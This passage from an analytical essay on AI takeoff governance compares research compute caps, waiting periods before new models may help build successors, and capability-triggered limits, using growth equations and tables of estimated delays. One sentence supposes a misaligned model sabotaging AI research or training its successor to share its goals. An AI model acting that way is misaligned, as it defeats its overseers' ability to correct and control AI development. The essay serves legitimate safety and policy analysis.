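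That reply is good but not conclusive. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that looked unimportant when its inventor tested it on small models in 2019 but proved crucial in large ones. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a handful of ideas that help only at large scale. If so, a company that could run only small experiments would overlook some of the best ideas.

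The speed-up at Anthropic does not help decide between these views. At roughly Cotra's estimate of ten times the labour, every elasticity in the table makes software progress roughly two to three times as fast. The elasticities give very different speeds only when AI does thousands of times as much research as people do now, so a bottleneck could go unnoticed until the takeoff is well under way. METR's staff saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks.

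Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, so compute would not limit progress until the late stages. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. A shortage of chips might therefore prevent the most extreme takeoffs, but it is more likely to slow the later part of one. Any ceiling it imposed would also rise as the stock of chips grew.

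A compute bottleneck would help regulators by making their most practical tool, limiting the compute available for experiments, more effective. When research is close to the ceiling set by compute, its pace is proportional to that compute. Cutting experiment compute to 31% of its original level would then cut the pace to about 31%, even if the company kept all its AI agents. With Greenblatt's exponents, the same cut would leave the pace at 59%.

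### Ideas that get harder to find

The growth law already accounts for diminishing returns. Their effect is easy to miss in 2026 because growing inputs have offset it. Before AI did much research, each improvement took more work than the last, but companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips every year.

When software progress runs twice as fast, further progress gets harder sooner, but hiring does not speed up. Cotra concludes that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. For example, under the growth law with β = 0.25, suppose that AI doubled the pace of software progress once and then stopped getting better at research. By the time software was two doublings ahead of its old trend, the pace would have fallen from 2 times to about 1.4 times the old one, and it would keep falling toward the old pace.

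If returns to research are low enough, they can prevent a software-driven takeoff, and they are the only brake discussed here that could do so permanently. Forethought estimates about a 60% probability that progress would accelerate at first, which leaves a substantial chance that returns are low enough. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but this is weak evidence about the future because growth in research compute would have concealed them.

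Diminishing returns also help a regulator. If a rule barred new models from AI research, progress would keep slowing without further intervention as the easy ideas ran out. But the rule would have to stay in place, because if a company were later allowed to use its best models, its researchers could work through the remaining, harder ideas many times faster.

### Larger projects take longer to build

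Developers have escaped their bottlenecks so far by buying more chips. Epoch AI argues that this gets slower as projects grow, because each new scale of spending runs into something that takes longer to build:

| What a developer needs | Size of its compute investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
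| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. These delays add up because investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather fund a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next, and each round takes longer than the last. Epoch AI calculated that a developer on OpenAI's path would own a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if growth continued unchanged, but around 2035 with the delays included.

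Spending does not yet show the slowdown. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast, and Josh You's more recent figures show its spending growing faster than that. Some projects have also been completed faster than usual. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A frontier developer can also grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while by outbidding other users, since Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Money is not yet the limit either, despite the fall in AI share prices this autumn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

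Long construction times slow the investment and hardware loops, but they do little to slow the software loop, which runs on existing chips. A chip factory ordered at the start of an 18-month takeoff would open long after the takeoff ended. Construction times therefore limit how much new hardware can be added during a takeoff. This postpones the hardware-driven part of the takeoff and, if software alone falls short, limits how far the takeoff can go.

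These physical limits make regulation easier in one respect. Nobody can secretly assemble a gigawatt data centre in a month, so governments can see years ahead roughly how much compute each developer will have. Regulation is still just as necessary, though, because these limits barely slow the loop that leaves the least time to react.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can grade the work. A developer can have a model attempt a million programming problems, check each answer automatically and reinforce whatever succeeded. This is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when a researcher chooses which question to pursue.

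METR's November tests included some tasks of this kind, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations is directly relevant to the software loop, because deciding what to measure is a large part of AI research.

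This weakness could stop the acceleration for a while. At Forethought's median returns, a human share of just over a sixth would be enough, and judging which experiments are worth running could easily make up that much. In that case AI would give companies a large but limited boost, much like the one METR measured, and the pace would level off.

There are two reasons not to count on judgement to slow the loop. First, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, from a lower base. Second, AI research is unusually easy to check, because researchers can test whether a change to a training algorithm lowers the model's error for the same computation. With enough chips, a company can therefore replace some of a good researcher's taste by trying more things. Anyone who expects judgement to hold back the loop should also expect research compute to matter more,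 since it makes those extra attempts possible.

Models' weak judgement about which research directions to pursue most likely delays a takeoff until that judgement improves. A rule could extend the delay by requiring people to choose the directions themselves. This would hold research back little as long as people choose better than models. Once models choose better, the rule would hold research back more and developers would be tempted to evade it, just when the takeoff would otherwise begin.

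### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. Their main claim is that hospitals, courts and companies have to change their procedures, responsibilities and habits before a new capability affects many people, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society more than capability does.

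The argument is strongest for the investment loop. Customers who take years to reorganise will also take years to pay, leaving developers with less revenue for chips. So far they have paid quickly. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, came to make up a larger share of the total.

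The software loop's only user is the developer, so it doesn't have to wait for slow customers. The developer's staff build the tools, understand them and have every reason to adopt them at once. The share of Google DeepMind's code changes that still need a person suggests that frontier developers have institutional friction too, but they can remove it much faster than a hospital could.

Slow adoption could therefore soften the first effects of a fast takeoff in capability on the rest of society without preventing the takeoff itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to use the time to reform institutions and make society more resilient. That is worth doing at any speed of takeoff, but it would not replace limits on the software loop. If AI became far more capable inside a few companies while the rest of the economy hardly changed, the public and its representatives would have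 little direct experience of the systems they needed to regulate.

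## Capping the computing power spent on AI research

A government could slow the software loop with a research compute cap, which limits how much of its computing power a developer may spend on improving future models. The developer keeps all its chips and would most likely use those above the limit to serve customers or make AI safer. Those chips can still earn money, so a cap costs the company less than an order to switch them off.

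A lot of chips would have to be moved to other uses. If a cap cut capability research from 64% to about 20% of the computing power at Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, the share used to serve customers would rise from 19% to 51%. Monitoring for misuse would grow from 4% to 11%, and so would research that hardly affects capability.

### What the proposals would allow

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of computing power for the permitted uses. A developer might have to spend at least 70% on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. It could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to safety nonprofits. Raising the customer minimum to 100% would amount to a pause, which the project sees as a stopgap. The project would start pacing aggressively at roughly the Automated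 Coder milestone, or immediately if that milestone is very near.

Larsen and Dean's November proposal caps capability research directly, at 15 to 20% of computing power, and lets companies divide up the rest. This cap allows three or four times as much capability research as the August version. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a California bill from December 2026 also includes a cap on research compute but does not yet set the percentage.

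felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes combining several limits. A hard cap would fix the total computing power that each company may spend on research in a year. Below the cap, a tax would start at a level that spares small companies and rise as a company approached the cap. A separate limit on the size of any one training run would serve as a backstop. Companies with an approved plan for managing faster progress safely would get a higher cap.

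A tax lets the most valuable research continue and prices out the rest, which is normally its advantage over a cap. In a takeoff, this could be a weakness because the companies willing to pay the most may be the ones with the strongest feedback loops. A fixed tax also becomes less of a deterrent as research becomes more valuable.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a tax would have to be high to have any effect. The company says that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, infers that Anthropic values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn from customers. A tax smaller than that difference would raise money without shifting any chips from research to customers.

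### How much time a cap would gain

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their cap covers experiments, AI agents, data generation and training, so a company could not escape it by replacing one with another.

A percentage cap can delay a company by no more than the time its research compute takes to return to its level before the cap, because the company's total compute keeps growing. The table below shows this maximum delay for a company that would otherwise use 64% of its compute for research, if its total grows 2.6-fold a year (the earlier figure for total AI computing capacity) or fourfold (the figure for Anthropic's spending). The third column uses Forethought's median exponents for labour and experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, the pace would fall in proportion to research compute.

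| Research share allowed | Research compute compared with no cap | Initial pace of algorithmic progress | Longest delay at 2.6-fold growth | Longest delay at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 50% | 15 months | 10 months |
| 15% | 23% | 42% | 18 months | 13 months |
| 10% | 16% | 33% | 23 months | 16 months |
| 5% | 8% | 22% | 32 months | 22 months |

The August minimums leave only 5% of computing power for capability research, but they belong in the 10% row because the AI Futures Project's simulation of them assumed that the published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% would.

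Gan's model can turn these upper limits into an estimate of the delay itself. It describes an 18-month takeoff, from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, while computing power doubles every six months. The pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so research capacity doubles every twelve months. If a company's research share falls from x₀ to x, the takeoff ends after t months, where:

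2^(t/12) = 1 + 1.83 / √(x/x₀)

The 1.83 is the research capacity the company would have accumulated in 18 months at full speed. In Gan's example, halving the research share delays the end by 4.1 months, but it would delay the end by 7.5 months if computing power weren't growing.

Putting Larsen and Dean's cut from 64% to 15% into this formula gives a takeoff of 27 months, a delay of nine months. If the pace of research fell in proportion to research compute, the delay would be nearly twelve months. A delay of about a year therefore looks reasonable, perhaps slightly optimistic if computing power does quadruple every year. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Gan takes the 18 months from an AI Futures Project example.

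Mistakes and cheating would shorten the delay. Larsen and Dean argue that thorough auditing could hold the error in a company's figures to about 6%. If a company used that margin to hide research on 6% of its computing power, the delay would shrink from nine months to about seven.

### Most of the delay comes early

The AI Futures Project points out that capping AI research at a constant percentage of computing power would cause most of the delay at relatively low capability levels, although extra time is worth more late in a takeoff.

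In Gan's formula, AI capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and an AI at 1 does research ten times as fast as an AI at 0 with the same chips. The next table compares the 15% cap with a rule that starts at the same level but freezes the amount of research compute.

| Rule | First half of the capability scale | Second half | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
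| No cap | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |
| 15% of a growing total | 23.4 months | 3.6 months | 27.1 months |
| The same starting amount, then frozen | 49.7 months | 15.7 months | 65.4 months |

Under the percentage cap, more than eight of the nine months of delay come in the first half. Progress starts at 48% of the pace without a cap but recovers to 82% by the end, because the company reaches the later levels with many more chips. Governments would gain time to prepare, but the most dangerous stretch would last only about three weeks longer.

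Freezing the amount of computing power makes far more difference than lowering the percentage from 20% to 15%, which adds only two months in this model. But a freeze would be much harder to sustain. If the company's total computing power kept doubling every six months, the frozen amount would fall below 1% of it within two years, and the company would be increasingly tempted to break the rule. A government could instead let the amount rise slowly, as felipecalerof suggests, or lower the permitted percentage each year.

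These figures leave out diminishing returns and any other changes at the company, so the contrast between the rules is more reliable than the number of months. A waiting period for new models would slow the later stages more, and elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine it with a cap (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*).

### Algorithms keep improving under a cap

A company with fewer research chips still finds better algorithms, but more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, based on the Llama and Qwen models. If that pace continued, better algorithms would take about 14 months to make up for a cut in training compute to 23%. A rule that restricted only training would therefore lose much of its effect quickly.

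Delaying training runs without slowing software research could also make progress more abrupt. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that unused improvements would pile up, and competitors might steal them. When the government finally approved a run, the company could apply them all at once. A cap on research compute slows the improvements themselves, so fewer would pile up.

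A research cap alone would still allow very large training runs. According to felipecalerof, the final training run takes about a tenth of a company's research compute, though that figure comes from one developer in one year. For Larsen and Dean's company, that would be 6.4% of its total computing power. Under a 15% cap, the company could stop most experiments and use its whole allowance for one run more than twice that size.

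Companies could shift computing power this way even without a cap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds that developers could keep expanding training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total computing power grows more slowly, by giving training a larger share. A separate limit on training runs would prevent this. It would also help with enforcement, because one enormous run is harder to disguise as customer service than thousands of small experiments are.

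Some progress would continue even if all the computing power went to customers. Companies could generate and save training data before the rule took effect, and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. Researchers elsewhere would also keep publishing. A cap on the amount of research compute would restrain only the largest developers, so the leading models would improve more slowly and smaller developers would catch up, leaving more companies close to the frontier.

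### Safety research that also improves AI

Much research makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a more useful research assistant. A company therefore has an incentive to relabel capability work as safety work, and a regulator who knows less about the research would often struggle to prove the label wrong.

The AI Futures Project would remove the incentive to misuse the safety research minimum by making companies publish the code and results of the research that counts towards it. A developer that used this allocation to improve its models would pay for all the computing power but share the benefit with every competitor. Publication would also expose blatant violations. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging the purpose of every experiment.

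If companies had to publish their production code, they would probably test safety methods on less realistic systems. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask outside auditors for more exceptions. It would start the minimum share for safety research at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability research, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked. Even 5% might be an increase for some companies. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, and research uses only part of its chips.

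Publishing deters a company that wants to get ahead of its rivals, but honest safety research can still produce useful capability improvements. Once published, these would help every developer, including foreign ones the law doesn't cover. In the first table above, the assumed spillover moves the August proposal from the 5% row to the 10% row and shortens the longest possible delay by six to nine months.

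Larsen and Dean handle the overlap between safety and capability research by counting any work that improves capability towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. AI classifiers and people would sort the company's computing jobs, and every report would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as harmless. This makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety research, but safety research with capability benefits would have to share the same 15 to 20% of computing power. A company under commercial pressure might cut that safety research first. A separate minimum for safety research would prevent this, provided that somebody could still tell which work qualified.

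The size of the overlap also affects how much a regulator needs to know before setting the rule. Gan compares a regulator who has to fix the shares in advance with one who already knows how safety research works. If safety work does not advance capability, the first regulator's lack of knowledge adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe in the main comparison. If safety work might advance capability, it can add 5.9 points. A pilot with a small safety minimum could measure the overlap before a government relied on a large minimum.

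### When serving customers feeds the loop

Moving chips from research to customers slows research only if the customers' use doesn't feed back into the developer's research. A developer can learn from customers' conversations with its models or use those conversations as training data. It could also pay another company to generate and filter data with the developer's own models. This would officially count as customer use, even though the other company would be doing the same work as an internal research department.

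The AI Futures Project's August proposal would ban developers from training on customer data and from buying AI-generated data. Larsen and Dean would allow training on customer data but count the computing power that produced it. In their example, 2% of the company's computing power both serves customers and produces training data, and counting it raises capability work to 66% of the total. The ban is simpler to state, but counting lets companies keep using customer data to improve their products.

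Neither rule fully covers research by outsiders. A start-up could rent a frontier model, use it to find a better training method and sell the method to the model's developer. felipecalerof would count any computing power or paid model use that a company controls and that benefits its research. That would cover a contractor doing commissioned work, but probably not an independent start-up that found a buyer after doing the research.

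Revenue from customers also feeds the investment loop. Under a 20% cap, Larsen and Dean's example company would use 2.7 times as much computing power to serve customers. If customers are waiting for capacity, as Anthropic's statement suggests, the company could sell much of this near current prices and use the revenue to buy more chips, including some for research.

Falling prices would weaken this effect. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one, so a small price cut raises use by a slightly larger percentage. At an elasticity of 1.1, selling 2.7 times as much would require cutting prices by nearly 60%, and revenue would rise by only about 9%. Demand may respond more to prices over several years, so a long-lasting cap could still strengthen the investment loop.

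### Who should give up the computing power

Larsen and Dean would take chips from capability research and give most of them to customers. Gan asks whether extra safety research should instead use chips that now serve customers, and uses a model to compare ways to reduce the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. The model starts with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

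The budget allows customers to lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Spreading that loss evenly over the takeoff raises safety research to 14.8% of computing power and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Imposing more of the loss early lowers the probability to 51%, because early safety knowledge protects against more of the later danger and customers lose less when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

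These probabilities depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from assuming that safety research works well. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe at about 99%.

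Customers provide all the extra computing power, so this policy does not slow the software loop, and every new capability arrives as early as it would have without the policy. If the assumptions hold, a government could make a takeoff safer this way, but the takeoff would be just as fast.

Taking the computing power for safety research from capability research, rather than from customers, gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. At the even 14.8% allocation, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the extra months spent with dangerous models would outweigh the extra learning time.

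Slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models. In addition, Gan assumes that capability research stops at the end of the takeoff, which frees its chips. If customers can use those chips immediately, a delay deprives them of a lot of computing power, and the chips for extra safety research should come from the customers' share. If they can't, some should come from capability research too. A real developer would probably keep using its chips for research towards superintelligence, which is closer to the second case.

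The current division of computing power supports the same conclusion. In Gan's model, research should contribute regardless of what happens to the freed chips once its starting share exceeds 64%, the share in Larsen and Dean's example. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

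Even when capability research should be cut, the best cut is usually much smaller than the proposed caps would require. If customers cannot use the freed chips, the best constant rule with the 11.5% budget lowers capability research from 50% to 41% and delays the end of the takeoff by little more than a month. Research falls to 20% only when the regulator accepts that customers will lose 69% of the services they would have received during the takeoff. The probability of catastrophe then drops from 75% to 20%, and the takeoff ends five and a half months later.

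## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

Under a waiting period, a developer keeps all its research compute, but for a set time after training a new model it has to do its research with older ones. A research compute cap instead limits the chips a developer can use for research, but lets it run its newest model on them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists a speed limit on self-improvement among five principles for legislation, alongside requirements such as risk assessments and outside testing. The passage, which Lifland reproduces, describes a range of ways AI can improve AI, from writing code to filter training data, which models have done for years, to a future model that might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei would draw a line between the two by barring a model with significantly greater capabilities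 from improving later models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving future ones.

### Which models may do the research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, under which only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could do AI research or help with it.

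A waiting period needs a start date, and "the end of training" is vague because developers keep adjusting a model after its main training run. SB 27, the California bill from December 2026, would count from the last change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to Lifland and colleagues, the developer could train the model further during the wait, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The bill exempts smaller models and does not yet set the length of the wait.

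annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a more exact starting point. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. For at least ten days after that, it could use this version of the model internally only for safety testing. The minimum could rise to 90 days, since more capable models may have problems that short tests miss, for example when many copies work together. Training could continue throughout. annawang decided against also blocking the training of the next version, because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and unused improvements to algorithms would pile up.

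Amodei's condition of "significantly greater capabilities" might let a company advance in steps too small to trigger a wait. annawang's version would make that harder by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small steps add up.

A freeze would restrict models by ability instead of by date. Developers could use any model below a fixed level for AI research, but none above it, however old. The AI Futures Project thinks one country acting alone could keep that level constant only if it were fairly high. The strictest version would ban the use of AI in AI research altogether.

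A freeze on model capability would still leave part of the software feedback loop running. A company could train a smaller model that is just as capable as the permitted one but needs less compute to run, and then run more copies on the same chips. A rule based on a model's age would delay that too, because the waiting period would also apply to the smaller model.

### Why software cannot become infinite under a waiting period

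In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, software first doubles in two months and becomes infinitely efficient after eight. A smooth version of this example has a growth rate of a × S^φ, where a is 0.30 a month and φ (phi) is 0.415. If research depends instead on the model of τ (tau) months ago, the equation becomes:

dS/dt = a × S(t) × S(t−τ)^φ

Suppose τ is two months, about the length of Amodei's shortest wait, and S starts at 1. For the first two months, the company can use only the model it started with. Software grows at a constant rate of 0.30 a month and reaches 1.83.

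From month 2 to month 4, the company does its research with the models from months 0 to 2. The growth rate climbs from 0.30 to 0.39 (0.30 × 1.83^0.415), and software reaches 3.6. From month 4 to month 6, the company uses the models from months 2 to 4, the growth rate climbs to 0.51, and software reaches 8.8.

The growth rate in each interval depends only on the values of S in the interval before. Those values are all finite, so the growth rate is finite, and S is still finite at the end of the interval. The same argument applies to each later interval, so software never becomes infinite in a finite time, however large φ is.

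The equation overstates how fast software grows, because it delays the rising difficulty of research along with the improvement in researchers. In reality, finding the next improvement gets harder as soon as software improves. Only the λ term of the growth law should wait:

growth rate of S = a × S(t−τ)^λ × S(t)^(−β)

In this example λ is 1 and β is 0.585, which gives the same φ of 0.415. The table shows S under each equation.

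| Month | No wait | Two-month wait, simple equation | Two-month wait, corrected equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 28 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| 8 | infinite | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | – | 200 | 24 |
| 12 | – | 7,900 | 72 |

Growth still accelerates under the corrected equation. Software doubles between months 6 and 8, almost triples between months 10 and 12, and reaches a million times its starting level after about 20 months. A millionfold improvement is the low end of Forethought's range for how far software could improve before reaching its limits, so ruling out infinite growth might make little difference in practice.

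The delay also grows beyond the two-month wait. With the wait, software reaches ten times its starting level three months later than it would without one, and it reaches 72 times its starting level more than five months later. Research is slower with an older model, so the next model arrives late and its own wait starts late.

Under a freeze, where the company could never use anything better than its first model, software would reach only about 7 times its starting level after one year and 17 times after two, because research would get harder while the AI researchers stayed the same. These figures hold only if the company cannot run the first model more cheaply.

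### How much time a wait would gain

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposals through the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence (the "ASI" of their title) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones:

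| Wait | Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

In both sets of results, the delay to the later milestones is about twice the wait. That fits the equations, in which the delay keeps growing as the takeoff proceeds. But the agreement between the two sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

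Lifland's figures for the longer wait apply it even to small improvements to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The delay would be shorter if companies could make those improvements without waiting. The two-week and four-week figures depend on companies keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has promised it only as an experiment and only for itself.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If software efficiency doubles every three months, as Forethought assumed, the newest software would be about 1.6 times as efficient as the software in use after a 60-day wait, and about 11% more efficient after a 14-day wait. People, chips and experiments are all still available during the wait.

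Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the gain from Anthropic's experiment differently. If there are six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic loses control, a 14-day wait for each generation gains 84 days in total. Häggström deliberately favours Anthropic by assuming that all progress stops during each wait. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, progress continues during the waits, and the gain is less than half as large.

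Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. He thinks a company should take any chance to delay a catastrophe it is heading for. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The length of a wait matters a great deal to a company acting alone. At today's pace, 14 days sets Anthropic back little, while nine months would leave its researchers with software about one-eighth as efficient as the best available.

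Amodei argued in September that pacing that gains even a year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Lifland welcomes Amodei's proposal but wants a longer wait, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

Longer waits would gain much more time, especially late in a takeoff. In the corrected example, software would reach about 28 times its starting level after 18 months with a nine-month wait, compared with more than 20,000 times with a two-month wait.

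### Postponing a training run

In November 2026, Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining (the main training run) for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing the frontier to safety projects. It would like other companies to slow down too, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

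In Lifland's modelling, the six-week postponement, three times as long as the 14-day wait, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The difference arises because the postponement happens once and does not stop research, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model and affects the research itself. During the postponement, Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms with its existing AI models, so the training run will start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The chips reserved for the run can do other work in the meantime. Lifland's estimate covers only the postponed run, so moving 100 people to safety work could slow Anthropic further. The postponement may still be worthwhile for the security and alignment work it allows, but it does almost nothing to slow the software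 loop.

### Waiting periods compared with caps

A cap slows research from the day it takes effect, because the company can run fewer experiments and AI agents. A waiting period slows research only a little at first, but more as progress speeds up. If software efficiency doubled every 11 days, as at Forethought's median just after full automation, a 60-day-old model would run on software about 44 times less efficient than the newest.

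The corrected equation can show how the time gained under each of the two rules would be distributed. The table compares a two-month wait with a cap strict enough to halve the pace of research throughout.

| Rule | First doubling of software | From 1,000 to 1 million times the starting level | From the start to 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 13 days | 8 months |
| Cap | 4 months | 26 days | 16 months |
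| Two-month wait | 2.8 months | 4.6 months | 20 months |
| Both | 5 months | 5.8 months | 30 months |

The cap doubles the length of every stage, but the last thousandfold improvement still takes less than a month. The waiting period hardly affects the first doubling but makes the last stage more than ten times as long. The example leaves out experiments and duplicated work, and it assumes returns of 1.7, which is above Forethought's median. With weaker returns, growth would accelerate less and the waiting period would add less time late in the takeoff.

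The AI Futures Project's modelling also finds that a wait allows faster progress than a compute limit at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. Over the whole takeoff, though, a strict cap may delay progress more than a short wait. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would add a year, more than twice the delay that Lifland expects from a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A percentage cap weakens as a company's computing power grows, but a waiting period does not get shorter. A company with ten times the chips still has to wait 60 days before its new model can help build the next one. However, the wait does not stop it from running more copies of the older model.

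A waiting period is also least burdensome if a fast takeoff was never going to happen, so the AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt rapid self-improvement could accept one. In the example, a two-month wait would stretch a two-month takeoff to between ten and eleven months, over five times as long. The eight-month takeoff would become two and a half times as long, a smaller proportional increase even though the wait adds more months.

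Tadepalli gives a reason to prefer caps for now. A waiting period limits only how useful AI is to the researchers, so it would not reduce whatever part of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra research compute. The case for a waiting period gets stronger as AI does more of the research.

Waiting has benefits besides slowing AI progress. A sufficiently capable but misaligned model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. Keeping new models out of research postpones that danger and gives testers time to find the misalignment. Developers might also release models publicly before using them internally, so governments and the public would learn what a model can do before it starts helping to build the next one.

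But early release widens the loophole for outside research, because a start-up could use the new model for work that the developer could not yet legally do, then sell the developer the results. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish waits that cover only internal use from "uniform" waits that also cover outside use. A uniform wait would close the loophole, but the public would lose its early view of the model, and customers would have to wait too.

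Either kind of wait requires auditors to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but exceptions for safety research would make it harder. Auditors would also need to know how the company uses its computing power because, as Lifland points out, it could otherwise run the forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use to moving computing power away from research. elifland and romeo rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, but say they could change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, using the cap to slow progress immediately and the waiting period to slow it later. If one rule proved much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

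SB 27 contains both the wait and the cap. Lifland and colleagues think it might gain a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. The two rules also make each other harder to evade. The cap would limit a company's ability to make up for using an older model by running far more copies of it. The company could still get more from its remaining chips by giving them to its newest model, but the wait would delay that.

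## Limits that depend on measured capability or risk

A conditional limit applies only once someone has measured a model, or a whole company, and found that it crosses a threshold, whereas a waiting period delays a new frontier model whether or not it is dangerous. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development. A conditional limit needs both, but a research compute cap can work without any evaluation of risk.

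A rule that ties limits to measured capability or risk must specify who does the measuring, what triggers a limit, what must then stop and what allows it to resume. The table compares four proposals from 2026, by Amodei; the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank; the AI Futures Project; and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

| Proposal | Who measures | Trigger | What must stop | What lifts the limit |
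|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | The company, government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | Unacceptable risk to the public | The model's release, internal use or training | Safety and security that match the model's capability |
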